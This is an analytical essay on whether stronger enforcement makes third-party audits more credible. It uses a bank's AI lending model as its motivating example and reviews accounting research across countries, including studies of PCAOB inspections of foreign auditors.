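# Does stronger enforcement make third-party AI audits more credible? Evidence across jurisdictions

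## What makes an audit believable, and what enforcement can add

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks an organisation's claims, or its compliance with a rule, and reports a conclusion for others to rely on. It is one form of assurance, along with certification and testing. Accountants audit the books of listed companies every year, surveyors inspect ships, and laboratories test toys and medical devices. Outside audits of artificial intelligence are newer and much less uniform. A few laws require them, and elsewhere companies buy them to reassure customers, insurers or regulators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judged that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains do.

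Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) gives the example of a bank that uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan. American law forbids the bank to discriminate in lending, and the EU's AI Act treats AI credit scoring as a high-risk use. An outside firm hired by the bank might run past applications through the model, compare the outcomes for different groups and write a report. Applicants never see the model or the data. At most, they see the report's conclusion and have to decide how much to trust it.

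The label "third-party" does not guarantee that an auditor is independent. By convention, a company's check of its own product is a first-party audit, a check by a customer or other contractual partner is a second-party audit, and a check by an "ostensibly" independent body is a third-party audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which uses the word "ostensibly", notes that a consultant hired by the company can carry the third-party label even though many people would refuse to call the work external.

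### Quality and credibility

The standard definition of audit quality, from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo in 1981, is the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. An auditor who finds 80% of serious problems and reports half of those has a 40% chance of bringing any given one to light. Better tools and deeper access to the bank's model would raise the share of problems the auditor finds but not the share it reports, which depends on whether it is willing to displease the bank.

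DeAngelo's phrase "market assessed" combines audit quality with credibility, which are better kept apart. Audit quality here means how likely the auditor is to find a serious problem and report it. Credibility means how far informed outsiders believe the conclusion, and an auditor deserves it only when quality is high. One can be high while the other is low, since investors can trust a famous firm's careless work and a careful audit can fail to convince anyone. Raji and colleagues point to HireVue, a seller of AI hiring tools, which commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. HireVue controlled how the findings reached the public, and conflicting accounts of the audit followed. Outsiders had poor grounds for judging the quality of ORCAA's work.

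Auditor independence, meaning freedom from financial, personal or political ties that would give the auditor a reason to shade its report, mostly affects how honestly an auditor reports what it finds. The most obvious ties are financial. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) singles out firms that both audit and sell consulting, which it calls a serious conflict of interest. Careers also create ties. Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, cites a British finding that two-thirds of finance chiefs at large companies had once worked for one of the Big Four, the accounting firms that dominate the market. AI adds a tie with no close counterpart in accounting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that an outside auditor may depend on a laboratory's voluntary, continuing grant of access to models and data for its own research. Such an auditor has a reason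 to stay on good terms with the laboratory even if the laboratory doesn't pay it.

### What enforcement means, and on whom it falls

Enforcement strength is how likely and how severe the consequences of a breach are in practice. Different people can face those consequences, and a country may be strict with some and lax with others.

Auditor oversight is the inspection and discipline of auditors by a public or professional body. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Enforcement against the audited party is separate from auditor oversight. For example, a regulator can fine a bank for discriminatory lending even if nobody supervises the firm that audited and passed the bank's model. Litigation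 risk is the auditor's exposure to damages claims from its client or from people who relied on its report. In 2018 an American court ordered the accounting firm PwC to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank in Alabama.

Legislators often tighten one of these and leave the others alone. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US Congress created the PCAOB and restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients, but did not fundamentally change auditors' liability. After the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, Germany raised the caps on auditors' liability to the companies that hire them and abolished the caps for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue. Either reform could be called "stronger enforcement", but they would affect an auditor quite differently.

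Statutes are also a poor guide to enforcement in practice. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases (17%) in which American companies had misrepresented their accounts. It was significantly less likely to charge the largest firms. Neither finding proves laxity, since auditors are not complicit in every fraud and the largest firms may do better work. Still, an auditor estimating its risk would consider that 17% before the maximum penalty. Oversight can also be compromised, and Coffee describes the indictment of KPMG executives accused of bribing PCAOB officials to learn which of the firm's audits the board was about to inspect.

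### Why an auditor might police itself

Legal scholars call auditors gatekeepers, meaning private parties who can block misconduct by withholding an approval that the wrongdoer needs. The optimistic version of gatekeeper theory holds that auditors need little enforcement, because a firm with hundreds of clients has a reputation worth far more than any one client's fee. Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, made this argument in an interview (Multinational Monitor, 2002). In the old days, he said, an auditor had to be irrational to risk its reputation for a client that brought in less than 1% of its revenue.

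In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee treated Enron's collapse as a prime example of gatekeeper failure. One explanation was that consulting had made each client far more lucrative. Frank Partnoy, another law professor, had already gone further in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* He argued that an auditor treats its reputation like any other asset and will sacrifice it when doing so is profitable. Suppose a gatekeeper can earn $5 for vouching that a security worth $25 is worth $50. Lying is the profitable choice if the fees it expects to lose later, discounted to today, total less than $5.

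Several circumstances weaken an auditor's incentive to protect its reputation. If buyers can't check an audit's quality afterwards, the auditor loses little by doing a bad one. A firm that is about to close has few future fees to protect. In a large firm, the employee who keeps a client happy gets a bonus that year but bears only part of any harm to the firm's reputation. Coffee adds that where only four firms can do the work, each may need only to avoid looking worse than the other three.

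The consulting explanation now looks weaker than the others. Coffee reports that consulting and other non-audit work supplied about 70% of the Big Four's revenue by 2017, but mostly from companies they do not audit. He also cites a study that found no significant link between a firm's consulting revenue and its audit quality once the post-Enron restrictions were in place. Coffee's own explanation is that managers choose the auditor, many of them want an undemanding audit, and investors cannot tell a good audit from a mediocre one, so firms compete on price and pleasantness. Firms in such a market still have reputations, but perhaps for being easy to work with.

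The theory that reputation keeps auditors honest fits AI auditors less well than accountants. Start-ups have little reputation to lose, and Langenbucher observes that capture by clients may be their rational strategy. Established accounting firms have reputations, but they earned them in another field, and they may already sell consulting to the companies whose AI they would audit.

### Negligence or strict liability

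If reputation is not enough, the law can make auditors pay for bad reports. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when such liability is justified for gatekeepers, parties who might be able to prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor gain most from it. For banks that underwrite share issues, Kraakman favoured a due-diligence standard, a form of negligence liability under which a gatekeeper pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, a gatekeeper pays whenever a statement it certified proves false, however careful it was.

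The main argument for strict liability is that it avoids costly disputes over whether an auditor took reasonable care. In those disputes, courts must work out what a reasonable auditor would have done, and auditors spend money on their defence that they could have spent looking for fraud. Partnoy therefore proposed in 2001 to abolish the due-diligence defence and let each gatekeeper publish the percentage of its client's securities-fraud damages that it would bear, above a legal minimum. Coffee also came to support a limited form of strict liability, capped at a multiple of the highest annual revenue the auditor had recently received from the client. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, compared the two schemes. If a client paid investors $400 million and had never paid its auditor more than $3 million in a year, the auditor would owe $40 million under a 10% share, but at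 most $30 million under a cap of ten times revenue. The two still disagreed about who should set the level of liability. Coffee feared that the four dominant firms would never compete to accept more than the minimum, while Partnoy thought a single published percentage would let investors easily see how far an auditor was willing to vouch for its client.

Opponents of strict liability reply that auditors lack police powers and cannot catch every fraud. They argue that auditors who cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones will charge every client for the average risk, so honest clients will pay for the dishonest ones. Pritchard (2005) argued for less auditor liability in *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*. Legislators have mostly sided with the opponents, and neither the United States nor Germany has adopted strict liability of auditors towards investors.

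Langenbucher thinks the idea transfers even less well to AI. Accountants check the books against concepts with a settled meaning, such as "materiality", but "fairness" and "explainability" have none, and the laws that use them are still changing. Nobody can therefore predict who would win a lawsuit or what insurance against one should cost. The auditor of the bank's loan model may have seen only enough to test for one kind of bias, which makes it a poor choice to bear the cost of every failure. The public will probably read its certificate as approval of the whole product. Auditors afraid of being sued would test more than the law requires and recommend unnecessary precautions. Langenbucher would rather rely on accreditation, independence rules and the disclosure of testing methods.

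Most of this is persuasive, but vague standards are a problem for negligence rules too. If nobody knows what a proper fairness audit involves, a court will struggle to decide whether an auditor was negligent. Partnoy preferred strict liability because care is hard to judge. Caps and percentages would also answer part of the worry about insurance. The objection about access is harder to answer, because no formula for damages helps an auditor find a flaw in data it never received.

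### A simple model, for illustration

A little arithmetic shows how these forces fit together. Suppose the auditor has found that the bank's model discriminates, and the bank wants a clean report anyway. The auditor will refuse when

p(S + R) > G

Here p is the chance that a false report comes to light, S the sanctions and damages that would follow, R the value of the reputation the auditor would lose, and G its gain from pleasing the client. The figures below, in millions, are invented for illustration.

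| Case | p | S | R | p(S + R) | G | Auditor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 10 | 5 | 0.75 | 2 | Signs the false report |
| Exposure more likely | 0.20 | 10 | 5 | 3.00 | 2 | Refuses |
| Sanctions doubled | 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 1.25 | 2 | Signs |
| Exposure likely, no sanctions | 0.20 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 2 | Signs |
| Smaller gain from the client | 0.05 | 10 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Refuses |

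With these penalties, the auditor becomes honest once the chance of exposure passes about 13%. At a 5% chance, the sanction would have to exceed 35 million to have the same effect. Raising p is more efficient than raising the fine because it also increases the expected loss of reputation, so inspections matter as well as the size of penalties. The last row requires no extra enforcement. If someone other than the bank chose and paid the auditor, G might shrink until even a small risk of exposure outweighed it.

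Enforcement against the audited party can affect the inequality in either direction. An investigation of the bank may expose the auditor's false report, which raises p. But a bank that faces a heavy fine for discrimination will also pay more for a clean report, which raises G. A regime that punishes companies severely but never investigates their auditors could make false reports more tempting.

The model assumes that the auditor has already found the problem, so it covers only the reporting part of audit quality. It also leaves out the disclaimer of opinion, in which real auditors can state that they will not give a conclusion on a point.

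Suppose instead that the auditor has examined the loan model carefully and found nothing wrong, but there is a 5% chance that its clean report is false and someone notices. Assume generously that outsiders forgive honest mistakes, so its reputation is not at stake. Under strict liability it still owes the 10 million if that happens, so giving an opinion has an expected cost of 0.5 million. If a disclaimer would cost it only 0.3 million in lost fees and goodwill, it will disclaim. Doubling the sanction helped deter the lying auditor, but it gives the honest one even more reason to disclaim.

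A negligence rule should fix this, because a careful auditor owes nothing, but only if courts can recognise care. Where standards are so unsettled that a careful auditor would lose half the time, the expected cost of an opinion is 0.25 million, just below the price of a disclaimer, so any serious increase in the sanction would make the disclaimer cheaper. Auditors may also pay after winning in court. PwC paid $50 million towards a settlement with investors in the Brazilian oil company Petrobras to avoid an appeal after a judge had dismissed the case against it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists, among the well-known flaws of such liability, that gatekeepers may work harder to escape it than to prevent wrongdoing. A country could therefore have very few false clean reports because its auditors commit themselves to very little.

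### Three expectations, and what would test them

People who disagree about how to make audits trustworthy are, in effect, emphasizing different terms in the inequality. Some expect enforcement to drive credibility, through p and S. If they are right, the same firm should do better work, and outsiders should believe it more, where inspectors visit and courts award damages. Others expect R to matter most, because a global firm has one reputation to protect everywhere. Its audits should then be about equally good in strict and lenient countries, and weak enforcement should matter mainly for little-known auditors. Coffee's diagnosis points to G, which implies that changing who selects and pays the auditor should alter the reports even where the law and the penalties stay the same. All three views can be partly right, and the useful question is which one explains most.

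Enforcement *predicts* credible audits if knowing how strictly a place enforces its rules improves one's guess about audits there that one has not yet seen. Testing this requires a measure of enforcement in practice, using counts of inspections, charges and payouts, and a measure of audit quality that the enforcers did not produce themselves. Inspectors' own findings are therefore unsuitable. Coffee reports that audit regulators around the world found deficiencies in 40% of the audits they inspected in 2017, down from 47% in 2014, and warns that such rates depend on how tough each regulator is and which audits it picks. A strict regulator could make its country's auditors look worse than a lax one would. The cleanest measure is a backcheck, in which someone independent repeats the auditor's work to see whether the original report was accurate.

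Counts of scandals have a similar defect, because they include only the misconduct that comes to light. Coffee's impression in 2019 was that scandals were spread fairly evenly between the United States and Britain, although American penalties and damages were often ten times as large. But American litigation also exposes misconduct that might have stayed hidden elsewhere, so the United States could have fewer bad audits than Britain and still have as many known scandals.

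Enforcement can also predict credible audits without causing them. Countries with strict enforcement tend to have other advantages, such as a free press and well-trained accountants. A forecaster can use enforcement as a marker for all of these, but a government deciding whether to raise penalties needs to know what enforcement itself changes. It needs comparisons in which enforcement changed while the auditors, their clients and the way the auditors were paid stayed much the same, or in which only the way they were paid changed. It also needs a separate measure of credibility, such as whether investors, lenders or regulators act differently after reading the report. There is no cross-country dataset of AI audits, so such comparisons have to come mainly from older fields.

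## Company accounts in 42 countries: legal protection and the large audit firms

Company accounts are the best place to look for such comparisons. Listed companies around the world hire outside auditors, and the same few audit firms work in nearly every country, under laws that vary a great deal. Comparing company accounts across countries can therefore show whether a global reputation is enough to keep an audit firm's work equally good everywhere.

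Francis and Wang (2008), in *The Joint Effect of Investor Protection and Big 4 Audits*, compared companies in 42 countries between 1994 and 2004. They examined whether reported profits are more trustworthy where the law protects investors better, and whether that depends on who audits the company. Their "Big 4" are Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, plus the large firms that merged or collapsed during those years, such as Arthur Andersen. They left out Japan, South Korea, India and Pakistan, where the Big 4 worked under local affiliates' names and the data did not reliably show which companies were their clients.

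### Measuring protection and profits

Francis and Wang used five indirect measures of legal protection. One is whether a country has common law, the English tradition that relies on private lawsuits, or a continental system based on legal codes. Another gives a country up to six points for the rights of small shareholders, such as voting by mail. The other three run from 0 to 1 and come from a 2006 study of securities law by the economists La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer. They measure how much a company must disclose when it sells shares, how easily investors can win damages from auditors and others over misleading disclosures, and how much power the market regulator has to investigate and punish, including its power over auditors.

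| Country | Common law | Shareholder rights (0–6) | Disclosure | Liability | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | 3 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Germany | No | 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Philippines | No | 3 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 5 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| United States | Yes | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

The last two columns are the closest measures of litigation risk and auditor oversight. But they are based on the law as written, which is why the Philippines scores higher than Britain on both.

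Francis and Wang also needed a way to judge the accounts without redoing the audits. Profit includes many estimates, such as sales that customers have yet to pay for, and managers can use these estimates to inflate profits. Accountants call the difference between profit and cash *accruals*. Francis and Wang predicted each company's accruals by assuming they would stay the same share of sales as in the previous year. If a company had accruals of $15 on sales of $100, and its sales then grew to $120, they expected accruals of $18. Anything above that counts as abnormal and suggests that managers were inflating profits.

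The second measure is how often companies report a loss. Managers often manipulate the accounts to turn a small loss into a small profit, so more reported losses suggest that somebody is stopping them. The third compares profits with share prices. A falling share price means investors have had bad news, and cautious accounting reflects bad news in profits sooner than good news.

### Better accounts, but only for Big 4 clients

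Accounts looked better on all three measures in stricter countries, but only for clients of the Big 4. Among other companies, none of the five kinds of protection had a statistically significant link with abnormal accruals or reported losses. Moving from the bottom to the top of the public-enforcement scale lowered Big 4 clients' abnormal accruals, relative to other companies', by 2.3% of a company's assets. The same move on the liability scale lowered them by 1.4%.

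Francis and Wang calculated that the median company in a common-law country would report 10.5% less pre-tax profit with a Big 4 auditor than with a smaller one. Big 4 clients in common-law countries also reported 4.7% less than Big 4 clients in code-law countries, just under the 5% that accountants conventionally treat as material. In common-law countries, a typical Big 4 client had a 14.4% chance of reporting a loss, compared with 10.3% for a typical client of a smaller firm. In a separate analysis of Big 4 clients alone, the chance was 11.8% under common law and 8.3% under code law.

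American companies made up about 30% of the observations in the accruals test and more than a third in the other two, so they might have accounted for the whole pattern. With them excluded, the pattern held for four of the five kinds of protection in the tests of accruals and caution, but for only two in the test of losses.

In countries where legal protection was close to zero, Francis and Wang found no consistent difference between the accounts of Big 4 clients and those of other companies. This counts against the idea that a global firm protects a single reputation everywhere. They point out that each firm is a federation of national partnerships, and that KPMG alone had registered 40 of them with the US audit regulator.

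The kind of law also seems to matter. Among Big 4 clients, stronger liability rules and shareholder rights were associated with better accounts on all three tests, while stronger public enforcement was associated with better accounts only on the test of reported losses. Public enforcement was also associated with a 2.3-point gap in accruals between Big 4 clients and clients of smaller audit firms, but about 1.5 points of that gap came from the smaller firms' clients looking worse in strict countries, which could be due to chance.

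An auditor so afraid of lawsuits that it pushed reported profits below their true level would also score well on all three tests, even though understated profits can mislead investors into selling shares too cheaply. The safest reading is that strict law makes the big firms less willing to tolerate inflated profits, the error most likely to damage an auditor.

### Conflicting results from fees and share offerings

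*Audit pricing, legal liability regimes, and Big 4 premiums* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2008), published in the same issue of the journal, seems to point the other way. It examined audit fees in 15 countries where they are public. Fees rose with the strictness of the liability regime. The Big 4 charged more than other firms under every regime, but their premium was smaller in strict countries. If higher fees buy more work, the gap in work between smaller firms and the Big 4 is narrower where the law is strict, presumably because the threat of a lawsuit makes all firms careful.

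Fees can also reflect market power. *Audit market concentration and audit fees* compared 17 countries and found higher fees where a few firms dominate, but only under weak legal regimes, and the relationship eventually reversed as the law became stricter. This pattern was more pronounced among smaller firms' clients, so it does not explain why the Big 4 premium is largest in countries with weak legal regimes. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023) found no significant link between concentration and fees across 33 countries as a whole. Choi and colleagues' 2008 study also had records of auditors' hours in four countries, and these fitted its predictions, which makes effort the more likely explanation for the fees.

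Khurana, Ni and Shi (2017), in *The Role of Big 4 Auditors in the Global Primary Market*, instead studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time. These shares are usually priced below what the market will pay. If they sell at $10 and close the first day at $13, the underpricing is 30%, about the average for the 14,029 offerings in the study, which covered 37 countries between 1995 and 2014. A standard explanation is that buyers know less than the company does and want a discount for the risk. A trusted auditor should therefore reduce the discount.

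Companies with a Big 4 auditor had 4.2 percentage points less underpricing on average, after controls for the country, the industry and the offering. The difference was significant only in the half of the sample with the weaker rule of law, where it was 9.5 points. When Khurana and colleagues split the sample by investor protection instead, the difference was 8.6 points under weak protection and insignificant under strong protection. They found a similar split between countries where companies manipulate their earnings a lot and countries where they do so less.

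Some of the conflict disappears once one asks what each study measured.

| Study | Outcome | Closest to | Gap between the Big 4 and other firms as law gets stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and Wang | Caution in reported profits | Audit quality | Widens |
| Choi and colleagues | Audit fees | Effort | Narrows |
| Khurana and colleagues | First-day jump in share price | Credibility | Narrows to about nothing |

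Francis and Wang suggest that an auditor's fees and effort need not match its judgement about a client's profits. In DeAngelo's terms, smaller firms in strict countries might look for problems almost as hard as the Big 4 but give way to the client more often.

The results on share offerings are harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Khurana and colleagues conclude that the Big 4 do better work where the law is weak because they care about their global reputation. But the results show only that investors demand a smaller discount when a Big 4 firm is the auditor. If Francis and Wang are right that Big 4 clients' accounts are no better than others in the weakest countries, investors there may be trusting Big 4 audits more than they should. The smaller discount may also be justified. A company with something to hide has less reason to pay for an expensive auditor, so hiring one may reassure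 investors whatever the auditor then does. A firm may also take more care over a share offering than over an ordinary year's accounts.

These results bear on whether enforcement and reputation are complements, each making the other more effective, or substitutes, each able to make up for the other's absence. The answer may depend on how strict a country already is. Where nobody ever exposes false reports, famous firms have no more to fear than obscure ones. With some enforcement, famous firms become careful first because exposure would also damage their reputation, and the gap between them and obscure firms widens, as Francis and Wang found. With much more enforcement, obscure firms have to be careful too and the gap closes again, which would fit Choi and colleagues' results. This explanation is a guess, and Francis and Wang's results can't confirm it because they fitted straight lines, which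 cannot reveal a gap that opens and then closes. It also doesn't explain the large effect on share offerings in countries with weak enforcement, unless investors there trust famous firms more than the quality of their audits warrants.

### Who chooses whom

Companies choose their auditors, and those that already keep honest books may be more likely to want a Big 4 firm. To try to account for this, Khurana and colleagues estimated how likely each company was to hire a Big 4 firm, given its size, debts, profits and underwriter. They then paired each Big 4 client with a company, usually in the same country, that was almost equally likely to hire one but had not. In countries with a weak rule of law, underpricing was still 7.4 points lower for the Big 4 clients. In the other countries, there was still no significant difference. Matching cannot account for traits that researchers do not observe,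 such as whether the managers are honest.

Francis and Wang controlled for size, debt and growth but did no matching. Another problem is that auditors choose their clients. A Big 4 firm that fears lawsuits may turn away companies with aggressive accounts, which will then end up with smaller firms. In strict countries, Big 4 clients would then look better and other firms' clients would look worse, even if no auditor changed how it worked. A hint of this is that, on two of the five kinds of protection, smaller firms' clients had significantly less cautious accounts in stricter countries, which Francis and Wang could not explain. If sorting is the cause, enforcement makes a Big 4 signature more informative without improving any audit.

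### Law on paper and money for regulators

Francis and Wang did not control for other differences between strict and lax countries, such as national wealth. They also tested the five kinds of legal protection one at a time, although these tend to occur together, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.65. A country with strong liability rules is likely to have strong disclosure rules as well, so either might explain the results.

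A more basic flaw in the public-enforcement index is that it counts a regulator's powers whether or not the regulator uses them. In *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, Jackson and Roe (2009) proposed counting staff and money instead. France scored high on formal powers, but its securities regulator had a budget of $28,900 per billion dollars of GDP, about a third of the average. Canada had nearly 39 securities-regulation staff per million people, while Spain, with a comparable GDP, had just over eight. Across countries, staff and budgets were modestly correlated with formal powers, at no more than 0.5. The correlation between the two leading indices of formal powers was −0.11.

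La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer had found that public enforcement did little for the size of stock markets, but Jackson and Roe reached a different conclusion when they reran the tests using regulators' staff and budgets as measures of enforcement. The new measures were significant in 14 of 16 appearances, against 3 of 12 for the old index. An increase of one standard deviation in a regulator's budget was associated with a near doubling of the stock market relative to the economy. Liability rules did badly in these tests, although they had done well in Francis and Wang's. Later studies have also contradicted the view that public enforcement matters little, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024), which previews a book chapter.

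Jackson and Roe had data on at most 53 countries, and a few outliers strongly influenced the results. Hong Kong has an enormous stock market and an unusually tough regulator. The reported budget of Nigeria's regulator, relative to GDP, was four times the American one, and Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point. When they used a statistical method that discounts outliers, regulators' staff and budgets remained statistically significant in only half of the fullest versions of their tests. They also think causation runs both ways, since a country with a large stock market has more reason to pay for a large regulator.

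Budgets are a poor guide to what regulators do with the money. Britain and the United States spent similar amounts, but American regulators imposed more public sanctions, while British regulators put more effort into other kinds of supervision. Counting fines would not solve this, because a widely feared regulator may rarely need to fine anyone. Much of a securities regulator's work, such as policing brokers and insider trading, also has little to do with auditors. Staff and budgets probably measure enforcement better than statutes do, but Jackson and Roe tested them against the size of markets, not the quality of audits.

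### When enforcement changes

Following the same countries over time avoids some of these problems, because a country's legal tradition stays the same from one year to the next. The European Union made such a comparison possible in 2005, when it began requiring listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. Shares became easier to trade afterwards, and many researchers credited the new rules.

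Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, suspected that something else was responsible. They asked regulators, academics and accountants at PwC when each of 56 countries had substantially changed its enforcement of financial reporting between 2001 and 2009. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom made such changes at about the time they adopted IFRS. (Norway is outside the EU but follows these rules.) The changes included creating new supervisory agencies and starting reviews without first receiving a complaint or seeing a scandal.

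Christensen and colleagues measured how easily shares traded partly by the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that the other side knows more than they do, so it gives some idea of how far the market trusts companies' disclosures. The gap also changes quickly. Companies end their financial years at different times, so the new regime reached some a few quarters before others in the same country, which helped to separate the regime's effects from other changes in the economy. Leuz (2015), in *EAA PhD Forum 2015 Presentation*, warned that simultaneous reforms are hardest to disentangle with slow-moving outcomes such as earnings quality, which Francis and Wang used.

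Trading conditions improved by 18% to 23% in the five countries that combined the new rules with new enforcement. Elsewhere the new rules brought little or no benefit, even in countries with strong legal systems, such as Australia. The 2005 requirement changed little for companies that had voluntarily adopted IFRS years earlier, but their shares also became easier to trade if they were in one of the five countries. Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey tightened enforcement after they had adopted IFRS, and Japan did so without adopting it at all. Such changes were also associated with easier trading.

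This is better evidence for enforcement than any comparison of strict and lax countries, though it has not settled the argument. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, read the same results as showing that the new rules mattered too. Christensen and colleagues say that they set out to test the effect of IFRS, not of enforcement, and that other changes, such as new audit regulation, may have come at the same time. The reforms concerned companies' own reporting, so enforcement was largely directed at the audited companies rather than their auditors. Traders may have gained confidence because auditors worked harder, or because companies behaved better once somebody was checking their accounts. A cleaner test would compare auditors that a regulator could inspect with auditors that it could not.

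## Foreign auditors that US inspectors could and could not examine

American law created such a comparison by accident. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB and requires it to inspect every firm that audits a company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including firms abroad. Foreign companies that list their shares in New York usually hire auditors at home, so American inspectors needed access to audit firms in many countries. Many governments agreed, but China and some European countries refused, at least for a time. As a result, companies that traded on the same exchanges, under the same American securities laws, differed in whether US inspectors could examine their auditors.

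### What an inspection involves

American audit firms used to review one another's work, until the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) replaced that system with its own inspections. The board is a non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 SEC-registered companies, and at least every three years otherwise.

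*Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) describes the inspection procedure. The inspectors ask for a list of the firm's audits and choose some to examine, favouring risky ones. They read the working papers, in which auditors record what they checked, and question the people who did the work. They check whether the auditor followed the board's standards, what it did about any errors in the client's accounts, and whether it was independent. They also examine the firm as a whole, including how it pays and promotes partners and how it decides which clients to accept.

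The board then publishes part of its report. Part I.A lists the most serious findings, which concern audits where the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion, although the client's accounts may still have been correct. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm deals with them within a year. The board can also fine auditors, bar them from auditing listed companies or cancel a firm's registration.

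An inspection is less thorough than a backcheck because the inspectors examine the auditor's files without rechecking the client's books or warehouses. But it still makes bad work more likely to be discovered, which raises p in the simple model above.

### Closed countries

The PCAOB began inspecting foreign auditors in 2005. By the end of 2012, 911 foreign firms had registered with it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*. The governments that kept inspectors out cited conflicts with their own laws and national sovereignty. In Europe the obstacles included data protection and professional secrecy rules, while China treated audit papers as potential state secrets.

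These reasons had little to do with how well any particular auditor worked, which makes the refusals useful to researchers. The refusals also show whether inspectors could open the files, which an index of legal powers does not. The companies all faced American disclosure rules and investors, so fewer other things differed between them.

The closed countries were still not a random selection. China's auditors might have done worse work than Canada's with or without American inspectors, so a fair test also has to look at the years before inspections began. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) covers both periods for foreign companies listed in the United States. It found no observable difference between auditors in the open and closed countries before the inspection regime. Afterwards, auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more "going concern" opinions,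 which warn that a client may not survive, and reported more material weaknesses in clients' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Their clients also manipulated earnings less.

Lamoreaux found this effect both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in countries that did not. If local regulators had already been doing the same job, American inspectors should have made little difference in the first group. Perhaps some local regulators were lax, or auditors took more care when a second inspector might visit. Either way, the existence of a national audit regulator seems to be a poor guide to how closely anyone supervises auditors there.

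### Whether investors noticed

Better audits may not earn more trust, because investors rarely see an auditor at work. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured trust through share prices. The more investors believe a company's profit figure, the more strongly they should react when it surprises them. Suppose analysts expect a profit of $2.00 a share and the company reports $2.10. If a surprise of that size used to lift the share price by 1% and now lifts it by 1.2%, investors' response has grown by 20%. Greater trust should also make the price fall further when profit is lower than expected.

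Gipper and colleagues measured how investors responded to earnings surprises by comparing each company's profit with the median analyst forecast and tracking its share price over the three days around the announcement. The PCAOB's inspections began with a limited review of the Big Four in 2003, followed by full inspections of all the large American firms in 2004. The control group was companies that traded in the United States but had large foreign auditors, which the first inspections did not cover. Relative to this group, investors' response to earnings surprises rose by almost 20%. The increase became statistically significant after the PCAOB released its reports on the 2003 reviews, and grew after the full inspections.

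The same law also made companies strengthen their internal controls, and this could have reassured investors without any help from inspectors. But the results were even stronger among companies exempt from the main requirement for outside checks on those controls. Nor was the increase concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had the most reason to win back investors' trust on their own. Small American audit firms provided another check, because the PCAOB took three years to reach them all. Comparing the firms it reached early with those it reached late requires no foreign companies, and this comparison also showed a stronger response once inspections had begun. (Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an economic adviser to it, though the board did not fund the study.)

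This is stronger evidence about credibility than the easier trading that Christensen and colleagues found, because the reform applied to auditors and researchers could separate its effects from those of other changes made at about the same time. But this evidence alone cannot show that investors were right to be more trusting.

### Better audits that nobody knew about

Shroff's study separates quality from credibility more clearly. An auditor in India, for instance, may have one US-listed client and dozens of others. The PCAOB can examine only the audit of the US-listed client, but the firm may become more careful with all its clients. Shroff compared the other clients, which American regulators did not supervise, with similar companies in the same country whose auditors had no SEC-registered clients. Both groups were subject to the same national laws, and every company kept the same auditor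 throughout.

After an inspection, the accounts of the inspected auditor's other clients improved, judging by their accruals. But those companies did not borrow or invest more until the PCAOB published its report on the auditor, which took an average of 863 days. Long-term debt then rose by 11.5%, from about 8% of assets to 8.9%, and investment rose by 10.9%, from about 4.6% to 5.1%. The accounts did not improve further after publication. Audits therefore seem to have improved more than two years before lenders responded.

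A later version of the study covered 35 countries. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, companies raised extra outside capital equal to 0.5% of their assets after US inspectors published a report on their auditor, and increased capital spending by 0.3% of assets. The size of these changes depended on the report's findings about the auditor, so lenders and investors apparently considered those findings and not only the fact that an inspection had taken place.

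The effect on investment was stronger for clients of firms outside the Big Four. This suggests that public inspection and an auditor's reputation can partly substitute for each other in convincing outsiders. Khurana and colleagues' finding that a Big Four auditor reduced underpricing mainly where the law was weak fits this interpretation. Shroff warns that the percentages probably do not apply to the United States, since many of the companies were in countries with weaker regulation and had little debt to begin with. Some of the effect attributed to the inspection report may also come from lenders taking a few years to notice better accounts.

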